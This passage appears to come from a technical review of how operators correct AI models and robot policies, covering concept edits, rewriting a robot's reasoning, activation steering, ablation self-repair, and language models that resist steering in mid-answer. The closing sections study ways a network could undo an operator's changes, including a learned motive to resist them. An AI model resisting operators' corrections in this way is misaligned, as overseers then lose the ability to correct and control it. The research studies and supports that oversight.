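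Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is necessary. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that can use only the listed concepts cannot identify a reptile if the list omits "scales". On this view, leakage is benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when people correct it. Developers can encourage this by training the model to give the right answer after all its concepts have been corrected. IntCEM supports the argument because it leaked more than the RandInt model in most tests but still made better use of corrections. A person who edits a concept in IntCEM is choosing between two lists of numbers, and either list can pass on leaked information.

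Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues show in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that this defence is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions for benign leakage. The residual channel should contain everything relevant that the concepts leave out, and information about each concept should stay in that concept's own variable. Verghese and colleagues prove that a model can meet the second condition exactly and the first arbitrarily closely, yet correct edits can still increase its error by any amount.

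This can happen because the residual channel stays fixed during the edit. In the game, the channel might carry a signal that "holding the key" is wrong in this frame, and the policy might have learned to reverse the concept whenever the signal appears. If the operator corrects the concept, the signal remains, so the policy reverses the corrected value. The agent has learned this compensation just by becoming more accurate.

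Verghese and colleagues also found that training for the case where every concept is correct does not reliably prevent harm when an operator corrects only some of them. Operators will nearly always make only partial corrections, since a model may have hundreds of concepts. The researchers propose adding a penalty during training whenever one more correction increases the error. Together, the two training goals substantially reduced the number of harmful partial corrections and the damage they did, without making the model less accurate.

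The defence of leakage is convincing where accuracy is the main aim. It is less convincing for an operator supervising a robot, because undeclared information still influences the robot's actions and the operator can neither read nor correct it. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges concerns that leakage may make edits much less effective in unfamiliar conditions, which is when an operator is most likely to step in.

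### When the operator is wrong

Most of these results assume an operator who never makes a mistake. For a yes-or-no concept, an operator who overwrites every value they disagree with replaces the model's accuracy with their own. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained a concept bottleneck on robot data with concepts such as whether a mug is in the microwave, and its average accuracy was 91.9%. An operator who is wrong about one such concept in ten would slightly lower that accuracy.

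*An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that accuracy fell markedly when researchers deliberately entered a few wrong values to imitate expert error. Labeling mistakes in the training data also reduce accuracy. A model trained on clean labels reached 99.8% accuracy after every concept had been corrected. One trained with 40% of its labels wrong did worse, even after every correction, than the clean model did with no corrections.

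Training a model to be receptive to edits makes this problem worse. IntCEM's accuracy fell drastically after a handful of wrong edits, while the RandInt model's fell less. IntCEM's drop was steeper when it selected the concepts for a person to edit, presumably because it selects the most influential ones.

The software could instead treat an edit as evidence. If the encoder gives "holding the key" a probability of 20% and the operator, who is right nine times out of ten, says yes, Bayes' rule raises this to 69%. This protects the agent from the operator's slips, but it also lets a wrong prediction made with high confidence override a correction the operator is entitled to make. Asking the operator to confirm an edit that contradicts a high-confidence prediction would catch some slips and leave the decision with the operator.

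There is little evidence about how accurately people correct concepts. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined a related question, whether wrongly detected concepts lead people to reject the model's correct answer. The effect differed between two forms of support (p = 0.042), and the errors had almost no effect in one of them. But the analysis was exploratory, and no trial had more than two wrong concepts.

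People also edit concepts to explore how a model behaves. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the experts' edits corrected errors, and the rest were exploratory. Among lay people who used accurate models, nearly three quarters of the edits were exploratory. The experts made fewer edits over time, which the researchers take as a sign that the experts had come to understand the model.

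Changing a concept's value to see what happens is harmless when the model only identifies birds, but a robot arm would act on every change. Its software could show the operator what the arm would do with the new value and wait for approval before moving it.

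## Rewriting a robot's reasoning or redrawing its path

A concept bottleneck gives the operator a short list of values to change. The operator can edit more in VLAs that write out their reasoning or draw a path before moving. In the two-stage version that Kadam and Parsa describe, the instruction reaches the motors only through that reasoning or path.

In many of these models, the instruction also reaches the action directly:

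P(reasoning, action) = P(reasoning | images, instruction) × P(action | images, instruction, reasoning)

An edit to the reasoning changes the action only through the last factor, where the images and the instruction can outweigh the new text. If the arm goes to the cup in 90% of attempts when the text reads "cup" and in 10% when it reads "bowl", changing "bowl" to "cup" raises the rate by 80 percentage points. If the arm goes to the bowl in 90% of attempts with either word, the edit has no effect.

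### Embodied chain-of-thought

Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this technique to VLAs. Before each action, the model restates the task, writes a plan, picks the current subtask and names a simple movement such as "move left". It then gives the gripper's position in the image and a box around each object. Robot recordings don't include such reasoning, so the researchers used other AI models to generate it for more than 2.5 million recorded steps. On tasks with new objects, scenes and instructions, the model succeeded 28 percentage points more often than the same model trained without reasoning.

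The reasoning can also show where a failure starts. When the robot failed to pick up a screwdriver, its reasoning showed that it had mistaken a hammer for the screwdriver.

Zawalski and colleagues tested corrections on their hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup. The robot had succeeded at these tasks only 32% of the time. In the new test, a person could interrupt each attempt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the robot's reasoning to fit the remark, and the robot acted on the rewritten reasoning for the next five steps. Success rose to 80%.

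Being told about a mistake would probably help any robot that could use the correction, so the researchers gave similar corrections to two VLAs that do not write out reasoning, using ChatGPT to incorporate each one into the instruction. Neither improved as much, which suggests that the correction worked better in the reasoning than in the instruction.

Zawalski and colleagues warn that a model's written plan could differ from its actions, although the two often matched in practice. A match is weak evidence that the text controls the movement, because the model could derive both from the image. The correction test is better evidence, but the instruction in it was always right, so the test doesn't show whether corrected text would override an instruction that named a different object.

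### Drawing a path on the camera image

Words can be too imprecise for correcting a movement. "Further left" doesn't specify how far, and "the other one" is ambiguous if there are three objects. *MolmoAct: Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space* (Lee, Duan et al., 2025) introduces a VLA that reasons with depths and positions instead of sentences. The model first estimates how far away each part of the scene is, then plans a path of up to five points on the camera image, starting at the gripper, and finally chooses an action.

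A user who disagrees with the path can sketch another one on the image in a web interface. The software draws the new points as a line on the camera image instead of putting them where the model's own path would have been. The model then chooses its action from the marked image and the instruction, skipping its usual depth and path steps, so the user bypasses the model's reasoning rather than editing it. The model can follow the line because about 40% of its pre-training samples showed an image with the correct path already drawn on it.

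Lee and colleagues tested this with a clean bowl and a dirty bowl. They gave a vague instruction such as "pick up the bowl", waited for the model to plan a path to one of them, and then tried to redirect it to the other with either a drawn path or new instructions worded by ten participants. They also gave new instructions to π0-FAST, a VLA that plans no visible path. They ran 15 trials of each method, scoring a trial 0.5 if the arm moved towards the correct bowl, 0.85 if it grasped the bowl and 1 if it lifted it.

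| Correction | Average score | Moved towards the right bowl | Grasped it | Lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn path, MolmoAct | 75% | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| New instruction, MolmoAct | 41% | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| New instruction, π0-FAST | 13% | 4 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The 75% that the paper calls a success rate is an average that includes partial credit. The drawn path changed the arm's target in almost every trial, but the arm completed the task in fewer than half.

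One likely reason is that a line on a flat image has no depth. A line that ends on the cup shows where the gripper should appear in the image, but the gripper would appear in the same place if it stopped ten centimetres in front of the cup. Lee and colleagues observed that the robot often followed the line within the image but moved imprecisely towards or away from the camera. They also found that drawn paths did not enable the model to complete more complicated tasks. They suggest using the model's own depth estimates to turn the line into a three-dimensional path, which would restore some of the reasoning that the drawing bypasses.

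The test's setup favoured drawing over words. The demonstrations for this task used only two instructions, one for each bowl, but half of the demonstrations took alternative routes so that the model would learn how drawn paths relate to movements. The participants' instructions were new to the model, and some were hard to interpret, such as "pick up the bowl further". The test shows that drawing can redirect a robot, but 15 trials of one task are weak evidence of how much better drawing is than words in general.

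### What MolmoAct2 keeps

*MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the depth estimates in a version called MolmoAct2-Think, which divides the image into a grid of 100 cells and gives each cell one of 128 depth codes. To save time, it predicts new codes only for cells where the image has changed and reuses the old codes elsewhere. The paper's main text describes neither a path that users can redraw nor a test in which users steer the robot.

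The successor therefore seems to have kept the part of the reasoning that is least useful for corrections. An operator can view the depth codes as a map of the scene, which may help explain a missed grasp. But a user who wants the cup instead of the bowl has nothing to correct in the depth map, since it already shows both objects in the right places.

Speed was a major concern in the redesign because, Fang and colleagues argue, earlier reasoning models were too slow for real-time control. Even with the reused codes, MolmoAct2-Think produces 12.7 actions a second, compared with 55.8 for the version without reasoning.

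### Guidance before the reasoning starts

*Guide, Think, Act* (Ling, Lian and colleagues, 2026) introduces GTA-VLA, which lets the user step in earlier. The user can mark a point, a box or a rough path on the main camera image, at the start of a task or when the robot goes wrong. The software turns the mark into coordinates and adds them to the instruction. The model then writes its reasoning, which covers the subtasks, the target's location and a path for the gripper.

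The model thus uses the mark in its reasoning, whereas MolmoAct's drawn line bypasses the reasoning. If the user clicks on the cup's handle, the model can name the cup as its target, choose to grasp the handle and plan a path there. The user can also read the reasoning to check whether the model interpreted the click correctly.

Ling and colleagues trained the model to use this kind of guidance, but they used software to generate it from existing robot recordings instead of collecting it from users, much as IntCEM's training simulated corrections to concepts. The robot can also work without the marks.

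A second, faster network controls the movements. It receives the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the neural activations that the larger model produced while reasoning, but not the written text. Changing the finished text would therefore do nothing unless the larger model processed the new version. The fast network also keeps using the latest available reasoning until the larger model finishes an update, so even a well-placed mark takes effect with a delay.

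Ling and colleagues report that a single mark substantially raised success in unfamiliar and ambiguous scenes. In their large-scale tests of ambiguous scenes, however, the simulator placed the marks using the exact positions of the objects. A person clicking in a hurry will be less accurate, so the benefit for real users may be smaller.

### Correct reasoning under a wrong instruction

None of these tests shows what happens when the reasoning and the instruction name different objects. An operator could easily cause this conflict, for example by asking for the bowl by mistake, noticing the error in the arm's reasoning and correcting it there without changing the original instruction.

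Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) created this conflict deliberately in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They used DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a short text about the scene and the next movement, carries out ten small actions and then writes a new text. The ten simulated tasks came from LIBERO-Goal, part of a standard set of robot tests, and included turning on a stove and putting a bowl on a plate. Software made the texts wrong by replacing object names with others from a fixed list, so "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box".

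The researchers compared four conditions. Each consisted of 600 episodes, with 60 for each task. Success always meant completing the original task.

| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Same, with the objects' names replaced | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

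The wrong instruction on its own lowered performance by 85.8 percentage points. Supplying the correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of those points, or 56% of the loss. Wrong reasoning text also misleads the robot, so only people entitled to correct the reasoning should have access to it.

The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of the reasoning. In both, the model received the same wrong instruction, started from the same positions and produced new reasoning equally often. To obtain the correct reasoning, the software ran the model on the current image and the correct instruction, saved the text and discarded the actions. It then ran the model again with the image, the wrong instruction and the saved text, so the correct instruction could affect the final action only through that text.

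The robot could not have identified the goal from the image either, because all ten tasks take place in the same scene and every goal is available in it. Replacing the text raised success on all ten tasks (p = 0.001), which would not have happened if the text had merely restated what the camera showed.

The gain varied widely between tasks. For turning on the stove, success rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, close to the 100% of the clean runs. For putting a wine bottle on a rack, it rose only from 0% to 10.0%, compared with 91.7% in the clean runs. With ten tasks, the average gain could plausibly lie between 32 and 64 points.

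Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the clean runs. The shortfall was 38.0 points. They had expected the reasoning, not the instruction, to determine which object the robot acts on, and they report this prediction as falsified. An operator who corrects the reasoning but leaves a wrong instruction unchanged should therefore expect only a partial effect. Where possible, the software should update both the instruction and the reasoning.

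Models also differ in how closely they follow the reasoning compared with the instruction. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another VLA, GraspVLA, in which the reasoning and the instruction described different tasks. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

### What the 47.8 points include

The gain combines the effects of removing wrong reasoning and supplying correct reasoning. A run with the wrong instruction and no reasoning would separate them, but the researchers did not include one. The shortfall could likewise come from the wrong instruction itself or from the difficulty of handling two contradictory texts.

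The saved text reached the model with its start and end markers doubled, which does not happen when the model writes its own reasoning, and this may also have affected the size of the gain. In a check of a single moment, the doubling changed the first action by up to about a quarter of its largest movement. The doubled markers contain nothing about the goal, so they can't explain why the robot returned to the right task.

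The experiment is a generous test of what an operator could achieve. The software supplied fresh, correct reasoning every ten steps, up to 30 times in one attempt, and the model itself had written all of it. A person would write in a different style and would not rewrite the text 30 times during one attempt. Zawalski and colleagues' single correction, held for five steps, is closer to what people would do.

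The wrong instructions were also unusual because most of the names on the list belong to objects that were not in the scene, so the robot often could not follow them. If a user says "bowl" instead of "cup" and the arm can reach a bowl, the wrong instruction might compete more strongly with the corrected reasoning, but the experiment did not test this.

### When language fixes the goal

The main result covers only tasks in which language alone determines the goal. LIBERO has three other groups of ten tasks, and in each of them the scene provides more of the answer:

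- In the Spatial group, the robot always puts a bowl on a plate, and the instruction only specifies which of two identical bowls to use.
- In the Object group, the robot always puts something in a basket, and each task has its own scene.
- In the Long group, the tasks have several steps, but eight of the nine scenes belong to a single task.

If a scene always appears with the same task, a policy can ignore the text. Jiang and colleagues' robots, for example, mostly ignored changed instructions. Correcting the reasoning of such a robot may have as little effect as correcting its instruction.

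Earlier measurements by Trinh and colleagues, made with an older software setup, fit this explanation. Replacing the objects' names in the reasoning lowered success by 19.3 points in LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points in the other groups. The researchers had decided in advance not to compare results across setups if the two differed, so they ran the full comparison only on LIBERO-Goal.

When a cup and a bowl are on the same table, the image does not show which one the user wants, as in LIBERO-Goal. Corrections to the reasoning are most likely to work in such scenes, provided the arm's training data included both requests in similar ones.

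### Training with the reasoning left out

A robot that can also act without reasoning can skip it when it needs to move quickly, and it copes better when the reasoning is wrong. When Fang and colleagues adapted MolmoAct2-Think to LIBERO, they left the depth codes out of a random half of the training examples. In the other half, they replaced 10% of the codes with random ones. They also added a gate, a learned factor between 0 and 1 that scales how strongly the codes influence the action. It starts at about 0.02, so the codes initially have almost no effect.

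With all three measures, MolmoAct2-Think succeeded in 98.1% of attempts, compared with 97.5% with intact codes in every example and no gate. The difference of about 12 attempts in 2,000 could be due to chance.

The same measures might make an operator's edits less effective. A policy that has learned to choose good actions from the images and instruction alone needs the reasoning less, so it may respond less when someone changes it. Random errors in training could have a similar effect, because an operator's correction to a few depth codes would look much like the errors the policy had learned to tolerate. This is an inference, because none of these papers compares how models trained with and without such omissions respond to edits. MolmoAct2-Think leaves out depth codes, and leaving out written reasoning could have a different effect.

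The risk probably depends on what information the reasoning adds. Software computes the depth codes for training from the same camera image that the policy receives, so in principle they add nothing new. In Zawalski and colleagues' training data, the phrase "move left" came from what the robot did over the next four steps. MolmoAct's training paths likewise came from the gripper's later positions. This information helps to predict the action even when the image and instruction leave several options open, so training encourages a policy to use it whenever it is available.

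For the same reason, a robot can learn to act without guidance and still use it when a user provides it. GTA-VLA can act without a mark, but a mark gives it information about the user's intention that the image may not show.

A designer could try to get both benefits by including edited reasoning in the training data. In some examples, the reasoning would name a different object from the instruction, and the demonstrated action would follow the reasoning. The robot would then have to read the reasoning to choose the right action, even if other examples contained none. To test whether leaving out reasoning during training makes edits less effective, researchers could train two copies of DeepThinkVLA, one with half of its reasoning left out, and repeat Trinh and colleagues' four conditions with both. If it does, correct reasoning should recover a smaller share of the loss in the copy trained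 with less reasoning.

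## Changing activations, and how networks counteract the change

Activation steering could work even on robots that have no written plan, named concepts or explicit goal estimate. The arm's user might turn a dial marked "slow", and software would adjust the signals inside the network while the arm moved. The adjustment can fail because it disrupts other signals the robot needs, or because later parts of the network cancel it. Researchers have studied the disruption mostly in robots and the cancellation mostly in language models.

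### Neurons that stand for "slow"

A VLA usually contains a language model made of a stack of layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers, adds its own contribution and passes the sum to the next layer. Part of that contribution comes from a feed-forward network, which adds up the outputs of many neurons:

contribution = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each neuron has a direction w, which stays fixed after training, and a strength a, which changes with the camera image and the instruction.

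*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) used the directions to work out what individual neurons stand for. A language model turns its final list of numbers into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Applying the same calculation to a single neuron's direction shows which words that neuron makes more likely. For example, one neuron in the language model behind the VLA π0 promoted "mouse", "keyboard" and "keys".

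Häon and colleagues found that many of a VLA's neurons still stood for recognizable concepts after training on robot data, even though the model outputs movements instead of words. Fewer than a quarter of the neurons had switched to predicting actions.

To steer the robot, the software picks a group of neurons whose top words fit a concept, such as "slow", and gives them all the same fixed strength c:

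steered contribution = Σ c·w (chosen neurons) + Σ a·w (all other neurons)

If a chosen neuron has a strength of 0.5 and c is 10, the software in effect adds 9.5 times that neuron's direction to the list. Later layers then use the changed numbers.

In simulation, Häon and colleagues steered the vision-language-action model OpenVLA through ten long household tasks. The gripper moved 27.73% further on average when they steered "fast" neurons than when they steered "slow" neurons. That figure compares two steered robots, so it doesn't show how far either differed from an unsteered one. Steering "up" neurons in the early layers alone had about a twelfth of the effect of steering them in the late layers alone.

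The team then trained a version of π0 on demonstrations with a real robot arm. In one task, people had lifted a toy penguin to different heights on its way to a basket, but the demonstrations were not labeled as high or low. In ten runs per condition, steering the "low" neurons produced the lowest paths. In a second task, the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Steering had more effect than adding a word such as "low" to the instruction, and randomly chosen neurons had very little effect. The "high" and "fast" neurons also made hardly any difference, perhaps because the model's normal movements were already high and fast.

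At each step of the speed test, the software calculated what the steered model would do, but the arm carried out the unsteered movement. The test therefore shows that steering changed the commands, but not that an arm following them would have finished the task slowly. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of neurons may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

### Why a fixed strength fails

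To put a mug in a microwave, a robot has to lift it and then hold it low enough to fit through the door. Software that keeps the "up" neurons at a constant strength pushes the arm upwards the whole time. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) show a case where the arm rose so far that it hit the top of the microwave.

Their method, CTRL-STEER, adjusts the strength while the robot works. They compared it with fixed strengths in four groups of simulated tasks, using OpenVLA and trying to raise the arm's height or speed. The last column averages the speeds they report for the four groups.

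| Steering | Success, height | Success, speed | Average speed when steering speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.37% | 71.37% | 14.2 cm/s |
| Fixed, c = 5 | 70.75% | 71.63% | 14.4 cm/s |
| Fixed, c = 10 | 71.25% | 57.88% | 14.1 cm/s |
| Fixed, c = 20 | 27.37% | 1.8% | 12.3 cm/s |
| Feedback controller | 71% | 72.5% | 14.3 cm/s |
| Learned controller | 73.88% | 76.12% | 14.2 cm/s |

The feedback controller is of a type that engineers have long used in thermostats and motors. It measures the error e, which is the target value minus the current one, and sets the strength at each step to

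c = 4.0 · e + 0.5 · (sum of all errors so far) + 1.0 · (e − previous e)

within limits of 0 and 20. Suppose the target height is 1 metre and the gripper is at 50, 60 and then 70 cm in three successive steps. The errors are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, so at the third step c is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.7. The 1.2 responds to the present gap. The −0.1 eases off because the gap is closing, which helps to prevent overshooting.

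The middle term compensates when the robot keeps undoing the change. A steered robot still sees its surroundings, and if its arm is higher than in the demonstrations, its policy may lower it again. A constant push then leaves the arm short of its target by a constant amount. If the gripper stays at 70 cm for ten more steps, the sum of errors grows by 3 and c rises to 3.3, although the present error is the same. This increase can overcome steady opposition from the policy, but it can also make the steering strong enough to ruin the task, so the strength has an upper limit.

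The learned controller can instead set a separate strength for each of the ten chosen neurons. Babu and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it both for steering and for completing the task. For instance, the controller can learn to stop lifting the arm at the microwave door.

Both controllers kept success near or above the unsteered rate, but they barely changed the arm's speed, as the table shows. The average stayed at about 14 cm/s against a target of 30 cm/s. Average height hardly changed either. In these tests, the controllers seem to have preserved task success mainly by steering very little. One possible reason for the weak steering is that the team searched for neurons using six direction words, including both "up" and "down", and the feedback controller gives every chosen neuron the same strength.

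Two smaller tests are more encouraging. In another set of simulated tasks, the learned controller raised OpenVLA's average speed from 16.93 to 21.38 cm/s and its success rate from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed strength of 20 raised the speed to 25.18 cm/s, but success fell to 14.9%. With a different VLA, the learned controller kept the arm high for much more of the time without lowering success. The gains in success probably come from the second reward, since the team trained a separate controller for every task. An operator could not use such a controller on a new task straight away.

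### Steering by reading the activations first

Another way to limit the damage is to intervene only when necessary. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, train a simple formula to read a feature, such as the gripper's speed, from the activations x:

reading = W · x + b

The operator sets a permitted range. If the reading is above the maximum, the software adds

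u = (maximum − reading) · W / ‖W‖²

and it uses the minimum in the same way if the reading is too low. If the maximum is 10 cm/s and the reading is 12, this is the smallest change that brings the reading down to exactly 10. If the reading is 8, the software changes nothing. In simulation and on a real arm, the VLA π0.5 kept to the set limits better and still performed its tasks, with about 1% more computing time.

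The formula guarantees only that the reading changes. Buurmeijer and colleagues distinguish features that software can read from features that it can control, and note that being able to read a feature does not imply being able to control it. For example, a target could be read from the activations of Jiang and colleagues' robots, but the robots did not pursue it. Timing also matters, because changing the activations cannot undo a grasp that the robot has already made.

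Speed and height are simpler to steer than the choice between a cup and a bowl. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, came closer to that problem by steering towards success in general. For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed attempts and trained classifiers to tell the activations apart. They then used a classifier's weights v as the steering direction:

new activations = r ± α · (‖r‖ / ‖v‖) · v

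Here r stands for the original activations, and α is the size of the change relative to them, from 3% to 20%. This α is not the arbitration weight.

Over 15 simulated tasks with unfamiliar layouts or backgrounds, steering raised average success from 44.4% to 66.2%. Steering in a random direction gave 44.0%, so the gain did not come from just disturbing the activations. On a real robot, successes rose from 18 to 38 out of 100 attempts. In one simulated task, the robot often picked up butter instead of alphabet soup after the two had swapped places. Steering raised its success from 39.3% to 90.0%.

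The classifiers detect failure, so moving the activations against their weights should help and moving along them should do harm. Yet in six of the 15 tasks, including the one with the soup and butter, Lei and colleagues moved the activations along the weights, towards what the classifier associated with failure. They did the same in both real tasks. They suggest that each direction represents some factor the robot can have too much or too little of, and they choose the sign and size of the change by trial on each task. It would therefore be wrong to read the soup-and-butter direction as "choose the soup". A direction also doesn't always transfer. When they reused this one in a scene where the robot confused the soup with salad dressing, success fell from 59.3% without steering to 46%.

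*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compares several vision-language-action models and notes that earlier steering studies changed one direction in one model on a fixed task. Its own findings were specific to each model, so a steering direction that works on one robot may need retesting after the manufacturer updates the model.

### When researchers delete part of a network

Steering assumes that a change in one layer carries through to the output. Researchers found reason to doubt this when they tried ablation on language models, deleting a component or replacing its output to see what it does.

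In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer, a part that brings in information from earlier words, with its output on unrelated prompts. The score of the model's preferred answer fell by much less than the layer had contributed to it. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the loss.

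Earlier researchers had suspected that networks learn to compensate for damage through dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of the network. But McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout, and were puzzled that it seemed to be protected against damage it would never encounter in use.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found a messier picture when they ablated smaller components, called attention heads, on ordinary text. They define

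self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the component's own contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from word to word. It was usually incomplete, but sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

Some of this compensation occurs because a language model rescales its list of numbers to a standard size before producing its scores. Removing an attention head tends to make these numbers smaller overall, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

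Another part came from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 10 to an answer's score, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 7, for a combined effect of 3. If researchers delete the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. The network appears to have repaired 70% of the damage, although no other part of it replaced the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed the models were repairing themselves intentionally, but came to think that much of the effect might be a by-product.

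Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (October 2026) go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that self-repair in general is a misreading of what ablation does. A deletion gives only one measurement, so it cannot distinguish a backup that switches on after damage from a neuron that was already opposing the signal. To tell these apart, they studied four language models that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict. They gradually varied the signal from these neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it, and measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict.

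A backup that switches on would stay flat until some dose and then rise. Most components followed a straight line instead:

support = own effect + γ · λ

A neuron with an own effect of 1 and a γ of −3 lowers the correct verdict's score by 2 in normal operation, raises it by 1 when the signal is gone, and raises it by 4 when the signal is reversed. Of 81 components downstream of the main neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights with a negative slope. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

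This is good evidence that opposition to the signal exists before anyone interferes, at least in this task. But the task has only two answers, and the researchers picked components whose directions promoted or suppressed words about truth and falsehood, so 52 out of 68 is weak evidence about networks in general. The response is also linear only between the normal and the reversed signal, and levels off beyond that range. Ahmad and colleagues also tested an older language task, where seven of the ten attention heads they could reach followed the law, all of them as counterweights.

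A standing counterweight weakens an operator's edit just as much as a backup would, but its effect is predictable. If it cancels 70% of any change, whatever the size, the operator needs a change about 3.3 times as large to get the full effect. This calculation is only an illustration, because McGrath and colleagues measured deletions, not steering. Large changes can also disrupt a task, as they did with the robots steered at a fixed strength of 20.

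### Activations that drift back to normal

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied how later layers transform altered activations. They rotated a model's activations on real text in a chosen direction, a little at a time, and passed each version through the next few layers. These layers brought neighbouring versions closer together near the original activations, but moved them apart at a ridge between the activations of two different texts.

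The researchers describe the result as a landscape of basins. A small push leaves the activations in the same basin, where the following layers undo much of it. If a push moves them into a different basin, the same layers keep them there. When the researchers moved Llama 3 8B Instruct's activations into a "refusal" basin at only the first word of its answer, the model refused a harmless request, and the activations for the later words mostly fell in the refusal basin too. An edit can therefore last after the steering stops, perhaps partly because the model's input then includes the refusal it has begun to write.

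On this view, a fixed strength fails because it overshoots some basins and falls short of others. To test this, Finlayson and colleagues steered an English text towards Chinese, choosing the strength separately for each word so that the activations landed at the bottom of the Chinese basin. On text unlike that used for tuning, the model's top choice was Chinese in 77.94% of cases, compared with 74.81% for the best fixed strength. The gain is small, but the method set the strengths using only the shape of the landscape, without tuning. The researchers call the work largely exploratory and studied only language models.

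Häon and colleagues' weak results from early layers would fit this account, since a change made early passes through more layers. Their own explanation, that VLAs represent movement mostly in the late layers, fits the results equally well.

### Recovering in mid-answer

Models can also recover visibly in their output. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and academic topics while steering them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probabilities and steered it towards body positions. It described standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and began a proper explanation. A judge model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The steering was still active during the second attempt, which contained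 a stray reference to optics.

They call this endogenous steering resistance, and count a case only if the model openly restarts and its answer improves. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered trials and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models stayed below 1%. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to watch for going off topic and return to the question, it restarted in 31.7% of trials and improved its answer in 14.8%.

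The researchers ran several controls:

- **No steering.** In 7,892 answers without steering, no model restarted, so the restarts are not a habit of these models.
- **Other directions.** Steering with directions taken from Wikipedia articles gave almost the same rate of recovery, 3.6%.
- **Switching off related signals.** Switching off 26 internal signals that differed between on-topic and off-topic answers cut recovery from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off 26 random signals of similar strength did not reduce it.
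- **Off-topic text without steering.** When the team gave the unsteered model the start of an off-topic answer, it restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases and about 95% of its corrections succeeded. In the matching steered trials, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and about half of the corrections succeeded.

In the last control, reading its own off-topic text was enough to make the model restart, so it does not need to detect the steering. Restarts were rarer with steering in this comparison.

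It is harder to explain how the model stays on topic after a restart, because the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared how well the steered model continued from three starting points in 447 cases. Its continuations scored 8.7 when nothing had been written yet, 30.4 after an on-topic passage as long as the model's correction, and 54.5 after the correction itself. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

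The other half might come from the wording of the correction or from some internal mechanism, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. It may also be smaller than it looks, because the paper defines resistance as cases where the second attempt went better. The corrections were therefore already selected for success, while the on-topic passages were not.

The study has other limitations. It counts only explicit corrections, so it misses cases where a model returns to the topic without saying so. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the five models, but it also differed from the others in design and training, so size may not be the reason it stood out. The team also chose which layer to steer partly because the effect was clear there.

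Resistance of this kind could protect a model from an attacker who tampers with its activations, but McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish a harmful change from a helpful one. What counts as off topic depends on the prompt. Suppose the user has asked for the bowl by mistake and an operator steers the robot's activations towards the cup. The cup is off topic given the instruction, so a model that is good at returning to its instructions would return to the bowl. Instructing the model to resist distraction, which a developer might do to defend against tampering, could make this worse.

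### Redundancy, error correction or a motive to resist

A network could counteract a change for three reasons. It might be redundant, with several parts able to do the same job. It might have ordinary error correction, which brings unusual activations or off-topic text back to normal whatever the cause. Or it might have learned to resist operators' changes because training rewarded it for defeating them.

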